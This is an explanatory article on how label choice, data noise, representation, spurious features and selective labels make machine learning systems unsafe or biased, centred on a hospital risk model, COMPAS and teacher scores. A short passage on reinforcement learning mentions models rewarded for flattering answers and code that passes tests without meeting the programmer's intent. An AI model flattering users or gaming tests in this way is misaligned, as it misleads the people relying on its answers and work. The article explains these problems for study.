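# How training data quality, preprocessing and outcome measurement affect the safety of machine learning systems

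## How data and measurements shape a model's behaviour

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers collect records of past cases, choose something for the program to predict or achieve, and run a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the output fits the records as closely as possible. The trained program is called a model. Some models make predictions, such as a patient's risk of falling ill or the chance that police will arrest a defendant again. Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, produce text, images or computer code. For both kinds, people decide what goes into the records and what counts as success, mostly before training starts.

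Safety here covers four kinds of harm. A model can lead an institution to make a wrong decision about a person, such as refusing care to someone who needs it. It can miss a hazard that people rely on it to catch, such as a tumour on a scan. A generative model can produce harmful output, from false medical advice to insecure code. A model can also have capabilities open to misuse, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and it leaves out bias, which the previous edition covered. This section leaves out job losses but includes bias, because much of the best evidence on data and measurement concerns it.

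### From records to a decision about a patient

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that places are scarce, so health systems need a way to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial model that does this. They had its inputs, its outputs and the quantity it learned to predict, which is rare for a commercial product and makes it possible to follow the model through each stage.

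Its developers first had to choose an outcome. The intended outcome was patients' need for care, which no database records. The developers instead used total medical costs over the year as the recorded outcome, which is the quantity in the data that the model learns to predict. Costs are a proxy, meaning a recorded outcome that stands in for an intended one nobody can measure directly. They are a poor proxy for Black patients, because the health system spends less on them at the same level of illness.

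The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. A claim exists only if a patient sought treatment and a provider billed for it, so even a complete set of claims describes the care people received, which may differ from the care they needed.

Raw insurance claims are rarely fit for training. In a project like this one, somebody has to merge the records of a patient who changed insurer, decide what an empty field means, and decide how to handle a million-dollar bill that may be a typing error. Preprocessing is all such work between collection and training. Each example also needs a label, the answer from which the model learns. For the hospital model, the next year's bills provide the label automatically. A model that reads X-rays needs radiologists to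 label each image, and they may disagree.

Developers then divide the data. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual practice: training data to fit the model, validation data to compare versions of it, and test data that should stay untouched until the final version is ready. The test estimates how well the model will perform on new cases, but only those that resemble the test data. The people the model is used on may not resemble the people whose data developers used to build it.

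In use, the hospital model turns each patient's claims into a risk score. The health system automatically identifies patients who score above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and refers those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considers whether the programme would help. People, rather than training, set these cut-offs, which determine who gets care just as much as the score does. A fault from the first stage may become visible only at this last one. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) reports this pattern from interviews with practitioners.

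### What training optimises

Write x₁ for the first patient's inputs and y₁ for that patient's label, and so on up to patient n. Write f(x; θ) for the model's prediction when its parameters have the values θ. A loss function L gives a number for how far a prediction lies from the label: the squared difference, say, or simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the recorded examples as small as possible:

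(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. The developers would prefer to minimise the true risk, the expected loss over all the cases the model could meet, but they cannot compute it because they do not know the distribution those cases come from. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents the average loss over the sample as the straightforward substitute, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a proxy for the risk. A central question in machine learning theory is when a model that does well on the sample will also do well on new cases.

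A larger sample does not close the second gap, which is between the labels and what the designers meant. The formula contains only inputs, labels and a loss. If y is a cost, training produces a predictor of cost, and a more powerful model will predict cost better. For this reason, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the term "risk" when the labels are known to be right and "disagreement rate" when they may be wrong. Training on real records minimises the disagreement rate.

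A model that matches its training labels more closely can be wrong more often. Suppose 1,000 patients with the same symptoms all have a certain disease, but doctors missed it in 600 of them. The records then label 400 patients "ill" and 600 "well". A model that answers "ill" for all these patients is always right but disagrees with 600 labels, while one that answers "well" is always wrong but disagrees with only 400. Minimising the average loss selects the model that answers "well", and would still do so with a million patients in the same proportions.

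### Random and systematic error

Whether more data helps depends on the kind of error in it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) illustrates this with a person's height. Readings from a ruler vary a little because the angle is off or the marks are coarse, but if the ruler is sound, the average of many readings converges on the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles does not remove the overstatement.

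The same thing happens inside a training set. Suppose a group of patients have identical inputs and each needs 10 nurse visits a year. With squared-error loss, the best prediction for the group is the mean of its labels. In the first case, every label is off by 4 visits, up or down with equal chance. In the second, the clinic's software also fails to log home visits, which lowers every label by a further 3. The table gives the range in which the model's prediction will usually fall (two standard errors either side of the expected value).

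| Number of records | Random error only | Random error plus 3 missing visits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 to 14 | 3 to 11 |
| 100 | 9.2 to 10.8 | 6.2 to 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.92 to 10.08 | 6.92 to 7.08 |

With four records, the range in both columns includes the right answer, 10. With 10,000 records, the model in the right-hand column gives an answer of almost exactly 7, because the extra data reduced the uncertainty without correcting the error.

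For yes-or-no labels there is an exact result, which Diochnos takes from work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. If each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, then

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate.

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 5% will disagree with 23% of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 10% will disagree with 26%. The better model still has the lower measured error, which is enough for training to favour it. But the gap between the models has shrunk from five points to three, and detecting a smaller gap takes more examples. Diochnos proves that the number of examples that suffices grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate, so this number is nine times as large at 40% noise as at 20%.

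Neural networks can learn from far worse labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then right, compared with 10 if all had been random, yet the best network still read 91% of clean test images correctly. Noisier labels required more data: reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 noisy ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. When the researchers skewed the noise towards one particular wrong digit, performance held up until that digit was nearly as common a label as the right one, a limit that the missed diagnoses above exceed.

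Random error can cause harm even when there is plenty of data. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard methods for noisy labels can produce a model that performs well across a population while individual patients face a "lottery of mistakes". Random error in the inputs is a separate problem. It can distort a model however much data there is, although Suresh and Guttag suggest that its effects cancel out with enough data. If blood pressure readings are noisy, some of the high readings belong to people with ordinary blood pressure, so the link between blood pressure and stroke looks weaker than it is. Adding more patients with equally noisy readings does not correct this. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns of the same problem, an estimate that is very precise but biased.

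Systematic errors in large datasets are easy to find outside machine learning. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with a benchmark from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. Both errors were far larger than the conventional margins of error, which are close to zero at these sample sizes.

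Some direct evidence suggests that consistent errors also harm models more than scattered ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The model first learned from problems with numbers of up to ten digits, then from its own answers to longer ones. In a further round of training, it tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels. Training on its own answers, which contained consistent mistakes, harmed it more than training on random labels of about the same accuracy. The experiment covered one small model and one type of task, but the result fits the theory.

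A team whose model performs poorly for a group of people needs to know the cause before collecting more data. Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model rates female job candidates too low. He also adds data on more women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

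Deliberate error is worse than accidental error. Diochnos sets out a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can alter both inputs and labels. A learning method can guarantee an error rate below 10% only if the adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples. Above that level, the adversary can make the data look the same whichever of two rules is correct, so the learner can't tell which one is, however much data it has.

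### Counting a model's mistakes

Suppose that doctors examine 1,000 patients and find that 100 of them need extra care. A model flags 80 patients, and 60 of those are among the 100. The other 20, who do not need extra care, are false positives. The 40 patients who need extra care but whom the model does not flag are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.

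Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94%, which sounds much better, but a model that selected nobody would score 90%. When the cases a model is meant to find are rare, as most hazards are, accuracy is a poor guide to how many it misses.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the hospital selected 200 patients and caught 85 of the 100, recall would rise to 85% and precision would fall to 42.5%. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a wasted place is compared with an untreated patient, and people affected by a model may judge that differently from its owners. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, the police may care most about not missing anyone high-risk, while residents may care most about not being wrongly classed as high-risk.

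All of these figures compare the model's answers with labels, and the labels in a test set usually come from the same source as those in the training set. In the example of the 1,000 patients whose doctors missed 600 diagnoses, a model that is always wrong scores 60% against the records, and a model that is always right scores 40%. This kind of test can show that a model has fitted its records badly, but finding out whether the records are wrong requires someone to measure the intended outcome in another way, as the examining doctors did.

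### How generative models learn

Developers train chatbots and other general-purpose models in stages, each with its own data and often its own measure of success. Before the first stage, they collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. A language model is typically trained to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it, so the text itself serves as the label and nobody has to write one. The training objective is the one given above, and the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the piece that came next. Learning to predict a false claim that appears often in the data lowers this loss just as learning to predict a true one does. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised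 chips, which makes it expensive to repeat if a fault in the data is found later.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers might use radiological images to prepare a model for hospital work, or examples of good answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People write some of these examples, and other models generate a growing share. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. In a set that small, each example influences the model more than any single web page does in pretraining.

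In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of being trained to reproduce fixed answers. Each output receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which outputs people prefer, often as predicted by a second model trained on their preferences. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Training now aims to maximise average reward instead of minimising average loss, and the model's own outputs become its training data. But the reward is a recorded outcome, like the hospital's costs. People may prefer an answer because it flatters them, and code may pass its tests without doing what the programmer wanted.

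Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it search the web or operate a computer. After release, they collect data on users' reactions and use it to adjust the system, often through further fine-tuning.

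## Choosing the outcome a model learns to predict

A project usually begins with a phrase, such as "patients who need extra care" or "defendants who will reoffend", which somebody must turn into a column in a database before training can start. Social scientists have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the social scientists' main tool, the measurement model, which describes statistically how something unobservable relates to things people can record.

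One of their examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A developer who uses recorded income to measure it assumes that a person's true income matches their status and that the recorded figure matches their true income. The first assumption fails for an artist with family money and few sales. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone on £1,000 a month, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

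The hospital model also relied on two assumptions: that cost equals need, and that bills record cost correctly. Only the first was badly wrong.

Developers seldom write down the assumptions behind their choice of outcome measure. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) regards these assumptions as hidden governance decisions. For instance, an employer that uses past salaries to measure employee quality carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into its hiring.

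### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test results as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score probably reflects something besides teaching. A similar check, recalculating claimants' incomes with the window starting on different days, could have exposed the fault in Universal Credit before it cost anyone money.

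Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, add other checks, such as whether two models trained separately for the same task give the same person similar scores. They also note that a very unreliable measure cannot be valid, but that reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a hospital bill shows the same total every time someone reads it, but that does not make the total a valid measure of the intended outcome.

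Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it and treat each as a matter of degree. For each aspect, the table gives a test that a school district could run on its teacher scores.

| Validity | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Show principals the scores of teachers they know and ask which look absurd |
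| Content | Does the measure cover the whole of the thing, and nothing else? | List what good teaching involves and mark which parts affect pupils' test results |
| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same thing? | Compare the scores with trained observers' ratings of lessons |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Check how closely the scores follow pupils' family income |
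| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | See whether pupils of high-scoring teachers do better years later |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the thing? | See whether scores rise over a teacher's first years in the job |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Track what schools teach once the scores affect jobs |

Value-added scores do poorly on several of these. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. One widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor or non-white pupils. Jacobs and Wallach think this is far more likely to be because the scores reflect existing inequalities than because better teachers avoid those schools. When jobs depended on the scores, some teachers taught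 to the test.

The usual test on unseen data answers none of the seven questions. Comparing two measures can also mislead if both have the same fault.

### Illness at equal risk scores

Obermeyer and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the hospital model. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured and in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, they had the model's risk score, the bills that followed, and the patient's diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. So they could check the score against health as well as cost.

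The model predicted cost well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit based only on the recorded outcome would have found little sign of racial bias.

The algorithm did badly when its scores were compared with patients' health. At the programme's 97th-percentile cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

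The explanation is that spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists, and higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

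To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the disparity. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, gave the place to the Black patient if he or she was sicker, and repeated this until the two were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the model was trying to predict, which isn't known when the scores are calculated. The rise therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model might not achieve all of it.

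### An example with two groups

A cost label can produce this result even when every prediction is correct. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, have identical needs on a scale from 1 to 10. Each point of need costs $1,000 a year in group A and $700 in group B. A model predicts every patient's costs perfectly, and a programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of $7,000 or more.

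| Need | Patients in each group | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | $10,000, enrolled | $7,000, enrolled |
| 9 | 20 | $9,000, enrolled | $6,300, left out |
| 8 | 30 | $8,000, enrolled | $5,600, left out |
| 7 | 50 | $7,000, enrolled | $4,900, left out |
| 6 or less | 880 | $6,000 or less, left out | $4,200 or less, left out |

Patients in group A qualify for the programme with a need of 7, while patients in group B must have a need of 10, which is 43% higher. The programme enrols 120 people from group A and 20 from group B. Giving the same 140 places to the neediest patients would enrol 70 from each group. As it is, 50 patients in group B with a need of 8 or 9 lose their places to 50 in group A with a need of 7.

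If a group's costs are lower by a fraction d at every level of need, its members must be 1/(1 − d) times as sick to reach the same cut-off. In the hospital data, the $1,801 difference is about 24% of the average white patient's yearly cost of $7,540, so the formula gives an illness gap of 31%. The measured gap at the 97th percentile was 26%, which is fairly close given that real costs do not rise in proportion to the number of illnesses.

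### Comparing candidate labels

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. They used the same inputs and training method for all three and changed only the label: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

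| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but the other models find it nearly as well. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, so a developer who compared only the accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the choice of label hardly matters. There are arguments for each label. Total costs fit the managers' aim of saving money, while avoidable costs fit a programme that works mainly by preventing medical crises.

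The model's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

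A health label also has faults. Chronic conditions enter the record when a doctor diagnoses them, so patients who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If Black patients get less care, as the cost figures suggest, a count of diagnoses could also understate their illness, though probably by less than their medical costs do.

Coston and colleagues propose a way to compare labels before training a model. The team building the model asks what it would want to know from an oracle that could answer any question about the future, then compares each available outcome with that ideal. For staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. One candidate label is a second call about the same child within six months. But people sometimes call when no harm has occurred, and at the same level of risk they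 call more often about poor families and families of colour. Another candidate is the child's removal from home, which is a more serious event but is recorded only for cases that staff chose to investigate. This problem is known as selective labels.

Some evidence supports using a child's removal from home as the label. Researchers who studied the hotline tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that children with higher scores for the risk of removal were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This is a test of predictive validity, because hospital visits were not the outcome the tool predicted.

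Data scientists may choose a label because it is easy to predict. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education, whom they recruited through their own professional networks. Participants often accepted an imperfect label if it made the work simpler or cheaper, but several had strict minimums for accuracy. One used a score of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Another, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart problems to kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. Kidney problems were easier partly because the inputs included measurements closely related to how the project defined them. That participant wanted to demonstrate a method and would have worried more about this in a clinic.

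A data scientist working on animal health needed 20 to 30 rounds of discussion with vets to agree on which records should count as a given disease. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease because test results existed only for patients who already looked ill to a doctor, but the clinic planned to use the model on everyone.

### Rearrest as a proxy for reoffending

American judges often consult a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They want to know, among other things, whether the person will commit a crime. COMPAS, a widely studied commercial tool, defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest.

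The arithmetic of the two patient groups also applies here. Suppose 30% of defendants from each of two districts reoffend after release, and police arrest 50% of the reoffenders in one district and 35% in the other. Ignoring false arrests, the rearrest rates are 15% and 10.5%, so a model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate defendants from the more heavily policed district 43% riskier, although they reoffend equally often. Unlike in the hospital, where patients whose need went unrecorded lost help, the harm here falls on the people whose offences police record most often, because they are more likely to stay in jail.

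The size of this error depends on the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. Researchers checking risk tools have therefore used arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion, and some have considered these arrests an almost unbiased measure. The paper finds that the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with features of the offence, including the offender's race. Narrowing the label to arrests for violent crime may well reduce the error, but a developer cannot assume that the error is gone.

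In the best-known dispute about COMPAS, journalists showed in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that among defendants with a high-risk score, Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate. Mathematicians later showed that no such tool can meet both standards if the two groups reoffend at different rates. But both sides used arrests to measure reoffending, so if arrests are biased, both sides' figures are biased too.

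Arrests are harder to replace as a label than hospital costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could use blood tests, which do not depend on what anyone paid, but nobody has a comparable record of the crimes each defendant committed without being caught. Comparing COMPAS with another risk tool does not help if that tool also learned from arrests.

### The dispute over predictive optimisation

Some researchers doubt that better labels can fix systems like these. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that applies a fixed test-score rule or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

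Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome differs from the intended one.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple formula with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Technical corrections cannot remove unequal error rates that come from unequal conditions in society.
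- A real chance to challenge decisions would cost much of the time and money that automation is supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Every system of this type has to choose a label, gather data and act on a prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the same faults in all of them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight, including COMPAS and the hospital model. They found at least partial evidence of every fault in all eight. The proxies are often weak. Wang and colleagues report that Facebook's proxy for suicide risk was whether someone had assessed a user as high-risk.

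Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that their systems do no harm, whereas at present outsiders have to show that a system is harmful. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, so there is no good justification for giving a system that is none of these power over people. The 2023 draft calls predictive optimisation as a whole "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead that it fails "on its own terms".

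The grid shows a fault for all 56 combinations of system and objection, but the evidence for more than half of them is partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. The grid also shows only whether a fault is present, so a small mismatch between label and goal counts the same as a large one, though only a large one may be a reason to scrap the system.

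Obermeyer and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding from the hospital model that "label biases are fixable". Changing the label removed most of the measured disparity without new inputs or a new training method. Wang and colleagues answer that some mismatch between the label and the intended outcome will always remain, and that it matters more in decisions about individuals than in social science, where researchers mostly use proxies to study groups. How far a label can be repaired seems to depend on whether anyone has an independent record of the intended outcome. Hospitals have at least a partial record but courts have none, so the objection is much stronger against COMPAS.

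Defenders can add that people use proxies too. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that nobody has to state the goal behind it. The rules that officials write tend to be crude, and hardly anyone tests whether they work. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) say that the fair comparison is with whatever an institution would do without the model. For housing aid, that would often be a list of priority categories that mixes medical need, local ties and ideas about who deserves help.

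In the hospital study, doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients whom the model referred to them, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little or none of the model's bias, but they could see its scores, so the comparison does not show what they would have done without it.

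Even if human decisions are worse than a model's, Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives to both, such as simple formulas that people can check by hand, published priority categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also argue that disagreement among officials keeps a debate about values going, while a model applies one set of values to everybody.

### Need and benefit

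Even a perfect measure of need would not answer the first of the seven objections. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assume that these are the sickest. Liu and colleagues distinguish risk from benefit using standard notation, in which Y(0) is a person's outcome without help and Y(1) is their outcome with it. A risk model estimates Y(0), while the benefit is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

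Suppose one patient has a 40% chance of going to hospital without the programme and 38% with it, and another has a 20% chance without it and 10% with it. A risk model ranks the first patient higher, but the programme reduces the second patient's risk by five times as much (10 percentage points rather than 2). Prediction is enough when the right action is obvious once the outcome is known. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas are known to work and carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues found that none of the real cases they studied was this simple.

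A person's need can be a poor guide to how much a service will help them. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of an American programme that sent unemployed people to compulsory job services if a model predicted they would claim benefits for a long time. The model predicted this better than earlier models, but the expected length of a person's claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

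Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because nobody sees the same person both with and without help. Estimating it usually takes an experiment, or strong assumptions about why some people got help and others did not. Liu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, accept that an institution may have good reasons to rank people by need anyway, such as a belief that the worst-off should come first even when help does less for them. They ask the institution to state that reason openly and not present the ranking as the most efficient one.

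An experiment can also test the label, the model and the help that follows together. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school suggested that the system had little or no effect on their success.

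## Who and what the data records

The label determines what a model learns to predict. The model's mistakes also depend on whose cases are in the training set, how accurately instruments measured them, and what incidental information the records contain.

### People who are missing or rare

Coston and colleagues use the term representation bias when the sample used to develop a model does not accurately represent the people the model is meant for. For example, insurance claims data omit uninsured people, and analysts who delete incomplete records may remove more people from some groups than from others.

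A group can also be present in the data but too small to influence training. In a hypothetical example, a blood marker above 10 indicates a disease in group A, while a marker above 7 indicates it in group B. The training set has 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and a tenth of each group has a reading between 7 and 10. If the model uses a single cut-off, setting it at 10 misses 5 sick patients in group B, and setting it at 7 wrongly flags 95 healthy patients in group A. Minimising the average loss selects 10, which classifies 99.5% of patients correctly.

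Adding group membership as an input would let the model use a separate cut-off for each group, but it would have only five patients from whom to learn the second cut-off. If the developers set aside a fifth of the records for testing, the test set will contain about one such patient, so they could easily miss the fault. More data from the neglected group would help here, unlike in the hiring example, because the group's labels are correct.

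### Instruments that work less well for some people

A pulse oximeter is a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with blood samples. When the clip showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

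A model that takes these readings as inputs will underestimate the danger to some Black patients. With accurate labels and enough data on each group, it could learn to correct for the difference. But if developers also use the clip to decide which patients count as short of oxygen, the labels contain the same error as the inputs.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies the incentives to fix such errors, using a mathematical model of a firm that accepts applicants whose scores exceed a cut-off. If the firm's data understate how likely members of one group are to be qualified at a given score, the firm sets that group's cut-off too high, while the other group's doesn't change. Turning away qualified applicants loses the firm money, but if the group is small, the loss is too small to give the firm much financial reason to improve its data. A fairness rule that ties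 the two cut-offs together gives the firm more reason to do so, because errors about one group then affect decisions about both.

### Irrelevant features that track the answer

Training rewards a model for using anything in the input that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance.

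A network trained on both sets of images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Another network could tell which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the images contained information about their source that the first network could have used. The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates in the two sets by selecting different images. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the first two sites. When one rate was ten times the other, the network's score improved at the first two sites but not in Indiana.

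Signs of treatment can dangerously mislead a model. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) tested a network that detected collapsed lungs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without one, the patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

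### Outcomes known only for approved cases

A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. Suppose 200 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 50, of whom 45 (90%) repay. A model trained on the approved loans will predict a 90% chance of repayment for each of the 200 applicants. That prediction may be wrong for the 150 the officer refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

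| Assumption about the 150 refused applicants | Repayment rate for all 200 |
|---|---|
| None would have repaid | 22.5% |
| Half would have repaid | 60% |
| They would have repaid as often as the approved | 90% |
| All would have repaid | 97.5% |

The approved loans are equally consistent with every row, and adding a million more loans approved in the same way would not change that. The loan officer may have noticed something in the interviews that the records leave out, such as a shaky business plan, in which case the true figure is below 90%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in judges' decisions. When a judge has information that the algorithm lacks, the data give only a range of possible answers.

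Exact answers require two assumptions: first, that among people with the same recorded details, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and second, that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A bank can then reweight its data. If it approves one in four applicants of a certain type, it counts each approved loan of that type four times. It can also impute the missing outcomes, or fill them in with predictions. The bank can check the second assumption against its records, but not the first.

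Comparing decision-makers can also supply some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the cases of a lenient judge who releases 90% of defendants will include outcomes for people whom a strict judge who releases 60% would have detained. Researchers can apply a model to the lenient judge's cases, simulate detaining the riskiest defendants until only 60% remain free, and compare the results with the strict judge's. This method does not show what would have happened to the defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

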